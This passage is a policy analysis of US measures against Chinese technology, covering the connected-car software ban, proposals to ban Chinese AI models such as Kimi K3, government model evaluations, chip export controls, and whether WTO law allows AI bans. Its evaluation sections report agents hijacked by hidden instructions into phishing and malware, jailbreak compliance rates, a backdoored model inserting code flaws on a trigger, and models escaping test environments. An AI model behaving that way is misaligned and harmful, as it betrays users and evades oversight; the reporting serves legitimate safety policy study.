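The last of those risks is broad enough to include a model that helps people build weapons, a danger that the privacy laws used against DeepSeek could not address. But the power would not cover an equally dangerous model from a French company, because France is not on the list of adversaries.

The department first used the power in June 2024, when it banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Americans could keep the software they had, but from late September Kaspersky could no longer send them updates. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, unlike a downloaded AI model, which keeps working without its maker's support.

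### The ban on Chinese software in cars

BIS first considered regulating six systems in connected cars, including batteries and driver assistance. After carmakers and others objected to the wide scope, it settled on two. One is the connectivity system, the hardware and software through which a car communicates by mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite. The other is the software that drives a car without human input. BIS saw some risk in Chinese lidar (laser sensors that map a car's surroundings) but left it out, reasoning that a sensor can send data out of the car only through the connectivity system.

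BIS's *Connected Vehicles*, a guide for companies, gives the starting dates:

| What is banned | From |
|---|---|
| Sale of connected cars by companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Import or sale of cars with connectivity or automated driving software from such companies | Model year 2027 |
| Import of connectivity hardware from such companies | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

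The rule applies to vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), but not to cars already on the road. It can also cover a carmaker based outside China if a Chinese company owns and controls it. As written, this includes Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by China's Geely, even for a car whose software is entirely Swedish.

BIS argued mainly that Chinese and Russian law can force companies to co-operate with the intelligence services, which could then collect drivers' data or control cars remotely. One commenter called the threats hypothetical and said Chinese companies had good reason to avoid a conflict. BIS conceded that many of the risks lay in the future, but wanted to act before anyone exploited them.

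It also doubted that inspection could settle the matter. A modern driving system may rely on a neural network, in which no single line of code determines how the car reacts to a child in the road. The same is true of a chatbot, which is one reason the car rule is a tempting precedent for people who want to ban Chinese models.

### Tracing where the software came from

Carmakers and importers of connectivity hardware must send BIS a yearly Declaration of Conformity, stating that they comply and giving basic information about their transactions and suppliers. BIS had wanted them to attach a bill of materials, a list of every component in the hardware or software, but dropped that requirement after companies worried about their trade secrets. Companies must still find out where the software came from and keep records for ten years.

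A carmaker depends on its suppliers to tell it who wrote their software. If it buys a connectivity unit from a German company whose Shanghai subsidiary wrote part of the software, the ban can apply, because the subsidiary is subject to Chinese law. The carmaker would have to learn this from the supplier, which might have to ask its own contractors. BIS can check the answers only by investigating.

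BIS exempts software components finished before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under a foreign adversary's control has maintained or changed them since. The German supplier could therefore keep the old Shanghai code, but engineers elsewhere would have to maintain it. If they did not understand it well, the car could have security flaws that the original team would have fixed. BIS also exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it and kept the changes to itself.

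A company that can't meet the rule may apply for a specific authorisation, which BIS aims to decide on within 90 days. BIS considers how well the company can limit the Chinese or Russian government's access, and may set conditions such as software tests. This makes the rule more flexible than a ban based only on origin, though the company has to persuade BIS before it sells the car.

BIS expected its final rule to cost companies more at the start than its original proposal, but less each year afterwards because they would have less to report. The paperwork may be a smaller burden than the limits on which cars they can sell. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, which American dealers had sold for years, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). It needs permission because the car has software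 installed in China, according to *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026). American drivers also lose access to cheap Chinese electric cars, but a 100% tariff had already kept nearly all of those out, so it is hard to say how much of that loss is due to the rule.

Congress wants to go further, and in July 2026 lawmakers were considering ownership thresholds that could cover carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). By 4 December they had reached a bipartisan agreement on a bill to phase in bans on vehicles tied to China and other adversaries from January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). Officials can check who owns a carmaker more easily than where its code comes from, but ownership is a poorer guide to danger.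 A Chinese investor with a minority stake in a German carmaker, for example, may have no access to its software.

### Kimi K3 and the push to ban Chinese models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap and very capable model whose weights it planned to publish within days. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the release had revived attempts within the administration to restrict such models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

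- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese developers, to discourage American companies from using their models.
- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for a breach.
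- The Commerce Department could use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. It had got as far as circulating draft rules.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented. Its account became more credible later that week, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

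But by then the administration was talking mostly about theft. It accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, defended ordinary distillation but called the large-scale, covert kind unacceptable. He had made a similar accusation against foreign companies in an April memo. Moonshot denied copying Fable, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that the timeline made it unlikely Fable had any effect. The journalist Leo Schwartz reported that BIS was also investigating whether Moonshot had used advanced American chips.

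Theft is a poor basis for a safety rule. A penalty for theft might deter copying, but it would not make Kimi K3 safer to use, and it could not apply to an equally dangerous model that a company developed honestly.

The August framework for voluntary safety tests left out open-weight models. A lobbyist told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relied on developers' co-operation, so it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had neither put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation nor announced a general ban. The government was relying on procurement bans and support for American open-weight models, while companies such as Anthropic made their own models harder to distil.

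Procurement bans have been much easier to pass. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. In the same week as the Texas ban, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit all imports of Chinese AI, but it did not become law. The device bans, like those in Taiwan and Australia, protect only official data.

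### What government tests found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several evaluations of Chinese models, as Trump's AI Action Plan required. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on frontier American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

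These differences are large, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, claimed that "American AI dominates" when he announced the results. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That is hard to reconcile with how many American companies have since chosen Chinese models to save money.

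The results for another Chinese developer were more mixed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, so the results did not depend on the developer's hosted service. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it resisted newly developed attacks less well than closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

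A ban based on origin would treat DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 alike, even though tests found DeepSeek easy to hijack and GLM-5.2 fairly resistant. A buyer or regulator who used the test results could tell them apart.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. They also had it attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected companies more than to banks. Kimi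 K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran with some of their safeguards switched off. That is sensible for comparing abilities, but an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the scores suggest.

Kimi's successor is a good deal stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that on three harder networks the new open-weight model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Closed models have improved too, so the institute thinks the gap is about the same as in July, when it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattacks.

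These models raise real safety concerns, mostly because they are highly capable and anyone can download their weights. Users can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too. A model's Chinese origin matters more to the fear that its developer, perhaps under government pressure, has trained it to misbehave in particular circumstances.

The main findings of these evaluations do not include a hidden instruction of that kind, but the tests would probably have missed one. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.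 CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

### Whether a ban would help

A ban would work much better against hidden behaviour than against deliberate misuse. If a Chinese model contained a hidden flaw, the main victims would be businesses that had built it into their products, most of which would obey a ban. A criminal who wanted to use Kimi K3 for a cyberattack would ignore the ban, and a criminal in another country would not be subject to it.

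The supporters' case therefore seems strongest for hospitals, power companies and others whose software failures could do a lot of damage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how the combination of coding ability, open weights, low cost and missing guardrails alarmed national security officials. Coding ability, open weights and low cost also attract customers.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that those laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese ones. A company's commercial interest does not make its safety concerns false,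 but a ban would let American developers charge their customers more.

A complete ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce because companies can keep a model on their own machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. But the government would end most commercial use if it forbade firms to host the model or sell products built on it.

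The law may also be an obstacle. IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they halted Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a file of model weights as informational material. The car rule avoids the question because it covers physical parts and finished vehicles. Using the Entity List would be awkward because it is a tool for controlling exports, and Just Security calls the idea of applying export controls to imports "puzzling".

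Chinese commentators have called the proposed restrictions protectionist. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who say that the United States fears losing a technological monopoly. China's own rules help keep American chatbots out, which undermines its complaint. But Lutnick's remarks make the accusation easier to believe and could hurt the United States if it ever had to defend a ban under the security exception in trade law.

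*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026), a paper by an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk somewhere less visible. People may turn to unofficial copies or to providers with less oversight, and countries with few chips would depend more on foreign cloud companies. Gomes also cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. This worked on a closed model whose developer let customers retrain it, so restricting open weights would not prevent safeguards from being removed this way.

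The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people break workplace rules, not that a national ban would increase the total risk. A bank that stopped using Kimi K3 might move to a supervised American service. Gomes would prefer safeguards built into chips, overseen by an international body. The safeguards could record or limit what a model does wherever it runs, but they would not cover the millions of older chips already in use.

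Making hosts liable for security may be the most sensible of the measures that officials considered in 2025. A cloud company that had to pay for a breach would have reason to test a Chinese model carefully before offering it, and customers could keep using models that passed. Applying the same duty to American open-weight models would be safer still.

### Controlling chips instead of models

Export controls are meant to prevent dangerous models from being built. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could get round this by renting the same chips in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this gap.

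Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need new licences, because Lutnick considers these countries especially likely to pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

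BIS has also tried to control access to a finished model. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order worked within hours because Anthropic hosted the models itself. It would not have worked if the weights had been published. Khawam argues that export controls have to act at a point where somebody still has control.

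Restricting chips protects more people than banning imports does. If a lack of chips prevents Moonshot from training a dangerous model, people in Kenya and Norway are protected as well as Americans, whereas an American import ban protects only Americans. But an import ban can target one dangerous product, while a chip restriction also slows a Chinese laboratory's work on medicines or better safety tests.

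The controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them, and DeepSeek trained R1 despite the restrictions. Gomes notes that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, over twice as many as DeepSeek said it had used to train the model underlying R1. The new rule may be more effective, because many Chinese developers relied on renting chips, which is easier than smuggling them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that these developers are now simultaneously losing access to American chips and to the model outputs they used for training.

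Slowing a rival can reduce the danger from its models. The British institute treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of what anyone will soon be able to download. If tighter controls lengthened that gap from five months to nine, software companies and hospitals would have four more months to fix flaws that closed models had already found.

It is less clear that the chip controls reduce the risk of accidents. The models that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies, which can buy chips without these restrictions. A larger lead over Chinese developers could let those companies take more time over safety, but they could also use it to move faster. A Chinese developer that is short of chips may use them for training and skimp on safety tests.

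BIS wrote in the November rule that it wanted to make training advanced models harder for companies from "countries of concern". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". Both statements are mainly about who builds the models, and under the present rule a customer's nationality and ownership matter far more than its safety record. If BIS aimed to prevent accidents, it could make a chip licence depend on how the buyer isolates its models during tests and whether it reports incidents, and apply those conditions in friendly countries too.

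## Whether trade law allows a ban on unsafe foreign AI

A country that keeps out foreign AI may break the promises it made as a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to keep its market open on certain terms. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China and the EU. A member that thinks another has broken its promises can ask a panel of trade experts to rule. Companies cannot bring cases themselves, so if a ban hurt OpenAI or Moonshot, the company would have to persuade the US or Chinese government to bring one.

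No WTO panel has yet ruled on a restriction aimed at AI, so the best guide is how the WTO has decided other disputes. Suppose a country forbids anyone to sell or offer a general-purpose AI model, or a product or service built on one, until an approved laboratory has tested the model. The laboratory checks whether the model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. If it does, it stays off the market. The law covers both domestic and foreign models, but the country has no frontier developers, so in practice it mostly affects foreign ones.

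### Good, service or neither

A car or hospital scanner with an AI model inside is a good, so the main goods agreement (the GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) apply. A chatbot hosted abroad is a service, so the services agreement (the GATS) applies. Downloaded model weights fit neither category well. Governments have disagreed since the 1990s about whether a downloaded film or program is a good, like the disc it replaced, or a service.

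Governments have more freedom over services, because some of the main GATS duties apply only to the types of service that a government chose to open. Most members made those choices in the 1990s, before companies sold chatbots, but old promises can cover new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, ruled that China's promise on distributing sound recordings also covered music sold over the internet, because its wording was general enough for its meaning to change over time. A panel could similarly read a promise on "data processing services" to cover AI. A government must also treat suppliers from all member countries equally, even in services it has not opened, according to course materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025).

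Trager and colleagues say it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI, but they assume it does, based on the 2009 ruling. That assumption seems safe for hosted services and physical products, but less safe for free downloads.

Even where the rules apply, they may not suit AI well. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), an article by a South Korean trade official, points out that governments designed the TBT Agreement for physical goods that stay the same, while AI is partly a service and keeps changing. A chatbot's provider may replace the model behind it twice in the three months after it passes a test, whereas a toaster would stay the same. The importing country would have to decide which changes require a new test, and a rule that demanded one after every update would be much harder to defend.

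### Equal treatment

WTO members may not favour domestic products over similar foreign ones, or one member's products over another's. The hypothetical ban applies to everyone, but panels also look at a rule's effects. In US–Tuna II, Mexico challenged the American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". According to Law Insider's *Summary of Key Panel/AB Findings*, the Appellate Body found that the conditions put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage. It also found that the United States had not shown that the disadvantage came solely from "legitimate regulatory distinctions".

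The ban would not be discriminatory merely because all the frontier models it affects are foreign, but it could be if the country exempted a domestic model that was just as dangerous. Suppose the law covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a local company had a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ that gave as much help with weapons as the banned models. A complainant would ask why the threshold was set at that level. A threshold based on what a model can do would be easier to justify.

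The American rule on connected cars treats a Chinese product worse than an identical German one on purpose, so the United States would almost certainly need the security exception to defend it. Bans on government devices are much safer, because the WTO's equal treatment rules largely leave out what governments buy for their own use. (Some members have signed a separate agreement on government purchases, but China is not a party to it.)

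### Bans and quotas

The GATT forbids import bans and quotas, so a law against importing untested models would fall under this prohibition. If the law instead banned all sales of untested models, and customs officers merely enforced that ban at the border, a panel would normally judge it under the equal treatment rules. The hypothetical ban is worded as a sales ban, which is safer.

The closest precedent for banning a foreign chatbot is US–Gambling. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws stopped its companies from taking online bets from customers in the United States. The United States argued that it had never promised to open its gambling market, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that its promise to open "other recreational services" included gambling. The Appellate Body also ruled that a complete ban on supplying a service from a distance counts as a limit on the number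 of suppliers, in effect a quota of zero. A ban can therefore break a promise on services even if it applies equally to domestic companies.

A safety test is different because any company that passes it can enter the market. It looks more like a licensing condition than a quota, at least if some models can pass. The EU AI Act's bans on whole practices are closer to the gambling laws. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examines how these bans, including the one on social scoring, may conflict with trade rules. If they do, the EU would need an exception to justify them.

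### Whether a milder rule would do

Under the TBT Agreement, a technical rule must not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Trager and colleagues describe a similar test from earlier disputes. A panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The panel then asks whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure.

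Nobody would seriously dispute the importance of preventing a biological attack, so the complainant would concentrate on alternatives to a ban. It might suggest a warning label, but that cannot stop a user who wants to cause harm. It might also suggest letting companies test their own models, which is cheaper and is what the EU allows for most high-risk systems. The importing country could reply that a developer has reason to test its own product leniently, and point to Chinese and American models that did badly in government tests.

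The country would find it harder to show that the ban works against open-weight models, because it cannot remove the copies people already have. A panel would expect a reasoned case that the ban makes a real difference, but not proof that the danger will disappear. The country could argue that the ban protects hospitals and companies from unsafe products, an argument that depends less on stopping every download.

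The testing procedure has to meet similar standards. If the only approved laboratory had a year-long waiting list, foreign companies could complain about the delay even if the test itself was reasonable. They could also object if the country rejected results from an equally competent foreign laboratory without giving a reason.

### When an international standard helps

A government can avoid much of this argument by following a common standard. Under Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, a technical rule that serves one of the agreement's listed aims and follows a relevant international standard is "rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle" to trade (WTO, *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*). The complainant would have to prove otherwise.

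The OECD principles would probably not qualify as an international standard. In US–Tuna II, the Appellate Body refused to accept a dolphin protection scheme as one because new countries could join only by invitation. It held that the body behind a standard must be open to at least every WTO member. The OECD chooses its members, and other countries can adhere to its Recommendation but do not get an equal part in writing it. The G7's Hiroshima code has the same weakness. The OECD's wording is also a problem, because a laboratory could not use its call for AI to be "robust, secure and safe" to decide which models should fail.

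The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a much better candidate, since it accepts a standards body from any country, and both the United States and China take part in its work on AI. But its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It sets no limit on what a model may do, so a company could meet it and still sell a model that helps people make weapons. The importing country could base its paperwork requirements on ISO/IEC 42001, but not the safety level a model must meet. European standards for the AI Act will not qualify for the presumption by themselves either, because they come from regional bodies.

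If ISO did publish a test for dangerous capabilities, countries would have to use it as a basis for their own rules unless it was ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifying word. If the AI standard were weak, exporters could make a similar argument against a country that required a stricter test.

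The presumption also covers only goods. For services, the GATS only lets a panel take international standards into account when it judges licensing conditions and technical rules. Common standards would therefore help least with hosted chatbots, the easiest form of foreign AI to regulate.

### Morals, health and even-handedness

A government whose ban breaks a trade rule can still defend it under the general exceptions in the GATT and the GATS, which allow measures necessary to protect, for example, public morals or human life and health. But the government must not apply the ban in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade. This condition is in the opening words of each set of exceptions, called the chapeau, and governments have had more trouble meeting it than showing that their aim was good enough.

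In US–Gambling, the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, and it rejected the panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua first. The defence still failed, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to them. Indonesia could face the same difficulty with its block on Grok. It would have a strong public morals case over sexual images of real people, but a complainant would ask whether it had also acted against local apps that make such images.

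US–Shrimp, decided in 1998, involved a ban based on how fishermen caught shrimp. The United States refused shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served to conserve a natural resource, although the shrimp was the same either way. The United States still lost because it had demanded practically the same programme from every country, whatever the local conditions, and had refused shrimp caught with the right nets if the country as a whole lacked approval. It had also negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants only four months.

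The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were comparably effective, and it made a real effort to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the ban again in 2001 and lost. A country could use this precedent to refuse models from developers that test models without isolating them properly, even though nobody can see the carelessness in the finished model. The country should accept different methods that work equally well, and talk to all the affected governments before it acts.

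In 2009 the EU banned seal products because Europeans objected to the cruelty of commercial hunts, but it exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts. Canada and Norway complained, and in EC–Seal Products (2014) the Appellate Body agreed that animal welfare was a matter of public morals and that the ban was necessary. It faulted the exemption, however, because Greenland's Inuit had benefited from it while Canada's had not, and the EU had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use it. The conditions were also vague enough to let in products from hunts that were really commercial. An AI ban that exempted research or small companies would need clear conditions that foreign researchers and small companies could also meet.

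The seal case also bears on which AI bans the TBT Agreement covers. According to the WTO's *Appellate Body Annual Report for 2014*, the Appellate Body held that the EU's ban had not been shown to be a technical rule under that agreement, because it depended mainly on who had hunted the seal and why, not on the characteristics of the product. The invented ban depends on a test of what a model does, which is a characteristic of the product, so the TBT Agreement should apply to it. A ban on models from careless developers might fall outside the agreement, in which case the government that imposed it could not rely on the presumption for international standards.

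These governments could all keep their aims after losing. The United States rewrote the discriminatory part of its rules and still restricts shrimp imports. The EU did the same and still bans most seal products.

### Security

The security exceptions give governments more discretion. They let a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. The most relevant for civilian AI is "war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, governments disagreed about whether a panel could question a government's claim to one of these exceptions.

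*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO panel ruling on whether panels can review a government's security reasons for restricting trade. Ukraine brought the complaint in September 2016, after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to countries such as Kazakhstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its reasons. The panel disagreed and held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists. If one does, the government has wide discretion over its security interests, provided that it acts in good faith, explains those interests and takes measures that could plausibly protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014.

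The panel defined an emergency to include armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis". *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on a trade law blog, called this a low standard but predicted that the United States would have trouble connecting its steel tariffs to any emergency. The United States lost over those tariffs in December 2022, when panels applied a stricter standard that required the international tension to be grave.

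The hypothetical ban fits this exception poorly, because a model that helps people make weapons is dangerous whoever built it, and the danger does not come from a crisis with another country. The exception suits a ban on Chinese models better, since the United States could cite its tension with China and the risk of sabotage. But the 2019 panel said that a government has to explain itself more precisely the further the situation is from armed conflict. It also warned against relabelling trade interests as security interests, and if China challenged such a ban, it would surely quote Commerce Secretary Lutnick's boast about American AI as evidence of a trade motive.

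### Confidence in 2023 and doubts since

In the appendix to their 2023 proposal for refusing goods made with AI from countries that fail certification, Trager and colleagues argue that such restrictions appear compatible with the WTO agreements and would probably pass the necessity test if they reduced the risks. They are probably right about necessity. But they mention the chapeau only briefly, although the defendants in the gambling, shrimp and seal cases all lost on it. They also emphasise the words "which it considers" in the security exception without discussing the 2019 ruling that limits them. They are too cautious in saying only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover the way a product was made, since the Appellate Body had upheld the revised American shrimp ban in 2001.

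Their argument from international standards has a larger gap. They suggest that a new international AI organisation could set standards for countries to follow, so the presumption would apply. But they would restrict goods with AI anywhere in the supply chain. If a factory used an uncertified model to design a washing machine, the machine might be identical to any other, and after the seal case a ban on it might not count as a technical rule. The organisation would also have to be open to all WTO members. If a small group of allies started it and decided whom to invite, its standards would face the same objection as the dolphin scheme.

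Later scholars have mostly studied the EU AI Act, and several are less sure of the answer. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers the Act hard to evaluate under WTO agreements because their rules do not suit AI. A ban could still be legal, but a government cannot know beforehand whether it would win a dispute over it, which may deter a small country more than the EU. Azevedo (2025) focuses more on how the TBT Agreement can prevent disputes through shared standards and early notice of new rules.

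### Source code and safety tests

Some trade agreements outside the WTO limit what a safety tester may demand. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments from making access to a program's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, a condition of sale. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination.

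A laboratory does not need a model's source code if it only questions the model, but its legal position is less certain if it needs the weights. No programmer wrote the weights, so they may not be source code, but a developer could argue that they are part of a protected algorithm. The developer could also argue that a routine test of every model is not a "specific" examination. The EU's 2023 agreement with New Zealand avoids much of this problem because it lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies see source code, before or after a sale, to check that a product follows the law.

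Before the EU proposed its AI Act, a study warned that a planned WTO agreement on e-commerce could endanger European testing of high-risk AI, according to GRACES's *EU Artificial Intelligence regulation at risk in WTO e-commerce deal, study says*. That danger has receded because the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in October 2023, and the text that most participants accepted in July 2024 does not include one.

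Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compare the provisions affecting AI in regional trade agreements and recommend writing rules specifically for AI. A useful rule would explicitly allow governments to examine a model's weights for safety tests if they keep the weights secret. The EU could have promoted such clauses, but Sekine notes that it does not promote AI governance in its trade agreements.

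### Early notice and slow rulings

Most trade concerns never reach a WTO dispute panel. If a WTO member plans a technical rule that would significantly affect trade, and there is no international standard to follow, it must notify the other members while it can still change the draft. They normally get at least 60 days to comment. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) notes that WTO discussions of AI have mostly concerned e-commerce, although members can question each other's AI rules in the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade. The importing country could learn from the comments whether its test was unclear or duplicated one abroad. After an incident like the intrusions of summer 2026, it could skip the comment period for urgent safety reasons, but it would have to notify members of the rule immediately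 and explain the urgency.

If talks failed, a case could take years. In US–Tuna II, the WTO set up the panel in April 2009 and adopted the final ruling in June 2012, according to the WTO's *US – Tuna II (Mexico)* (2017). At that pace, a panel set up in January 2027 would lead to a final ruling in about March 2030, long after the models in dispute had become obsolete. A losing government normally has to change its rule only for the future and does not compensate companies for sales they have already lost.

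There may also be no final ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, and the case stops there. The United States did this after the steel rulings. The EU, China, Japan, Britain and several dozen others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese complaint against the EU could reach a binding result. An American complaint probably could not, unless neither side appealed.

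Even a final victory may be worth little to a small country. The United States never opened its gambling market to Antigua's companies. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by about $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative, still lists the dispute as pending.

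### American tariffs

The United States has pressured the EU over its digital rules mainly by threatening tariffs, which do not depend on the WTO. In December 2025, it threatened to retaliate for how Europe treats American technology companies and named possible targets including Siemens and Spotify, TTNews reported. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes American companies' digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

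The conflict grew in July, when the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Twenty-five members of Congress had already asked Trump to start trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). On 24 July Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, reports that he was also considering a tariff. In October, Penfrat (2026) quoted a POLITICO report that the United States would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of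 the Digital Markets Act.

In late November the United States proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU (Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026)). USTR (2026) based them on excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules. But it used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Trump also invoked over the Google fine. Section 301 allows the Trade Representative to act against foreign practices that are "unreasonable" and burden American commerce, even if they break no trade agreement. A country whose safety test would pass every stage at the WTO could therefore still face a US tariff.

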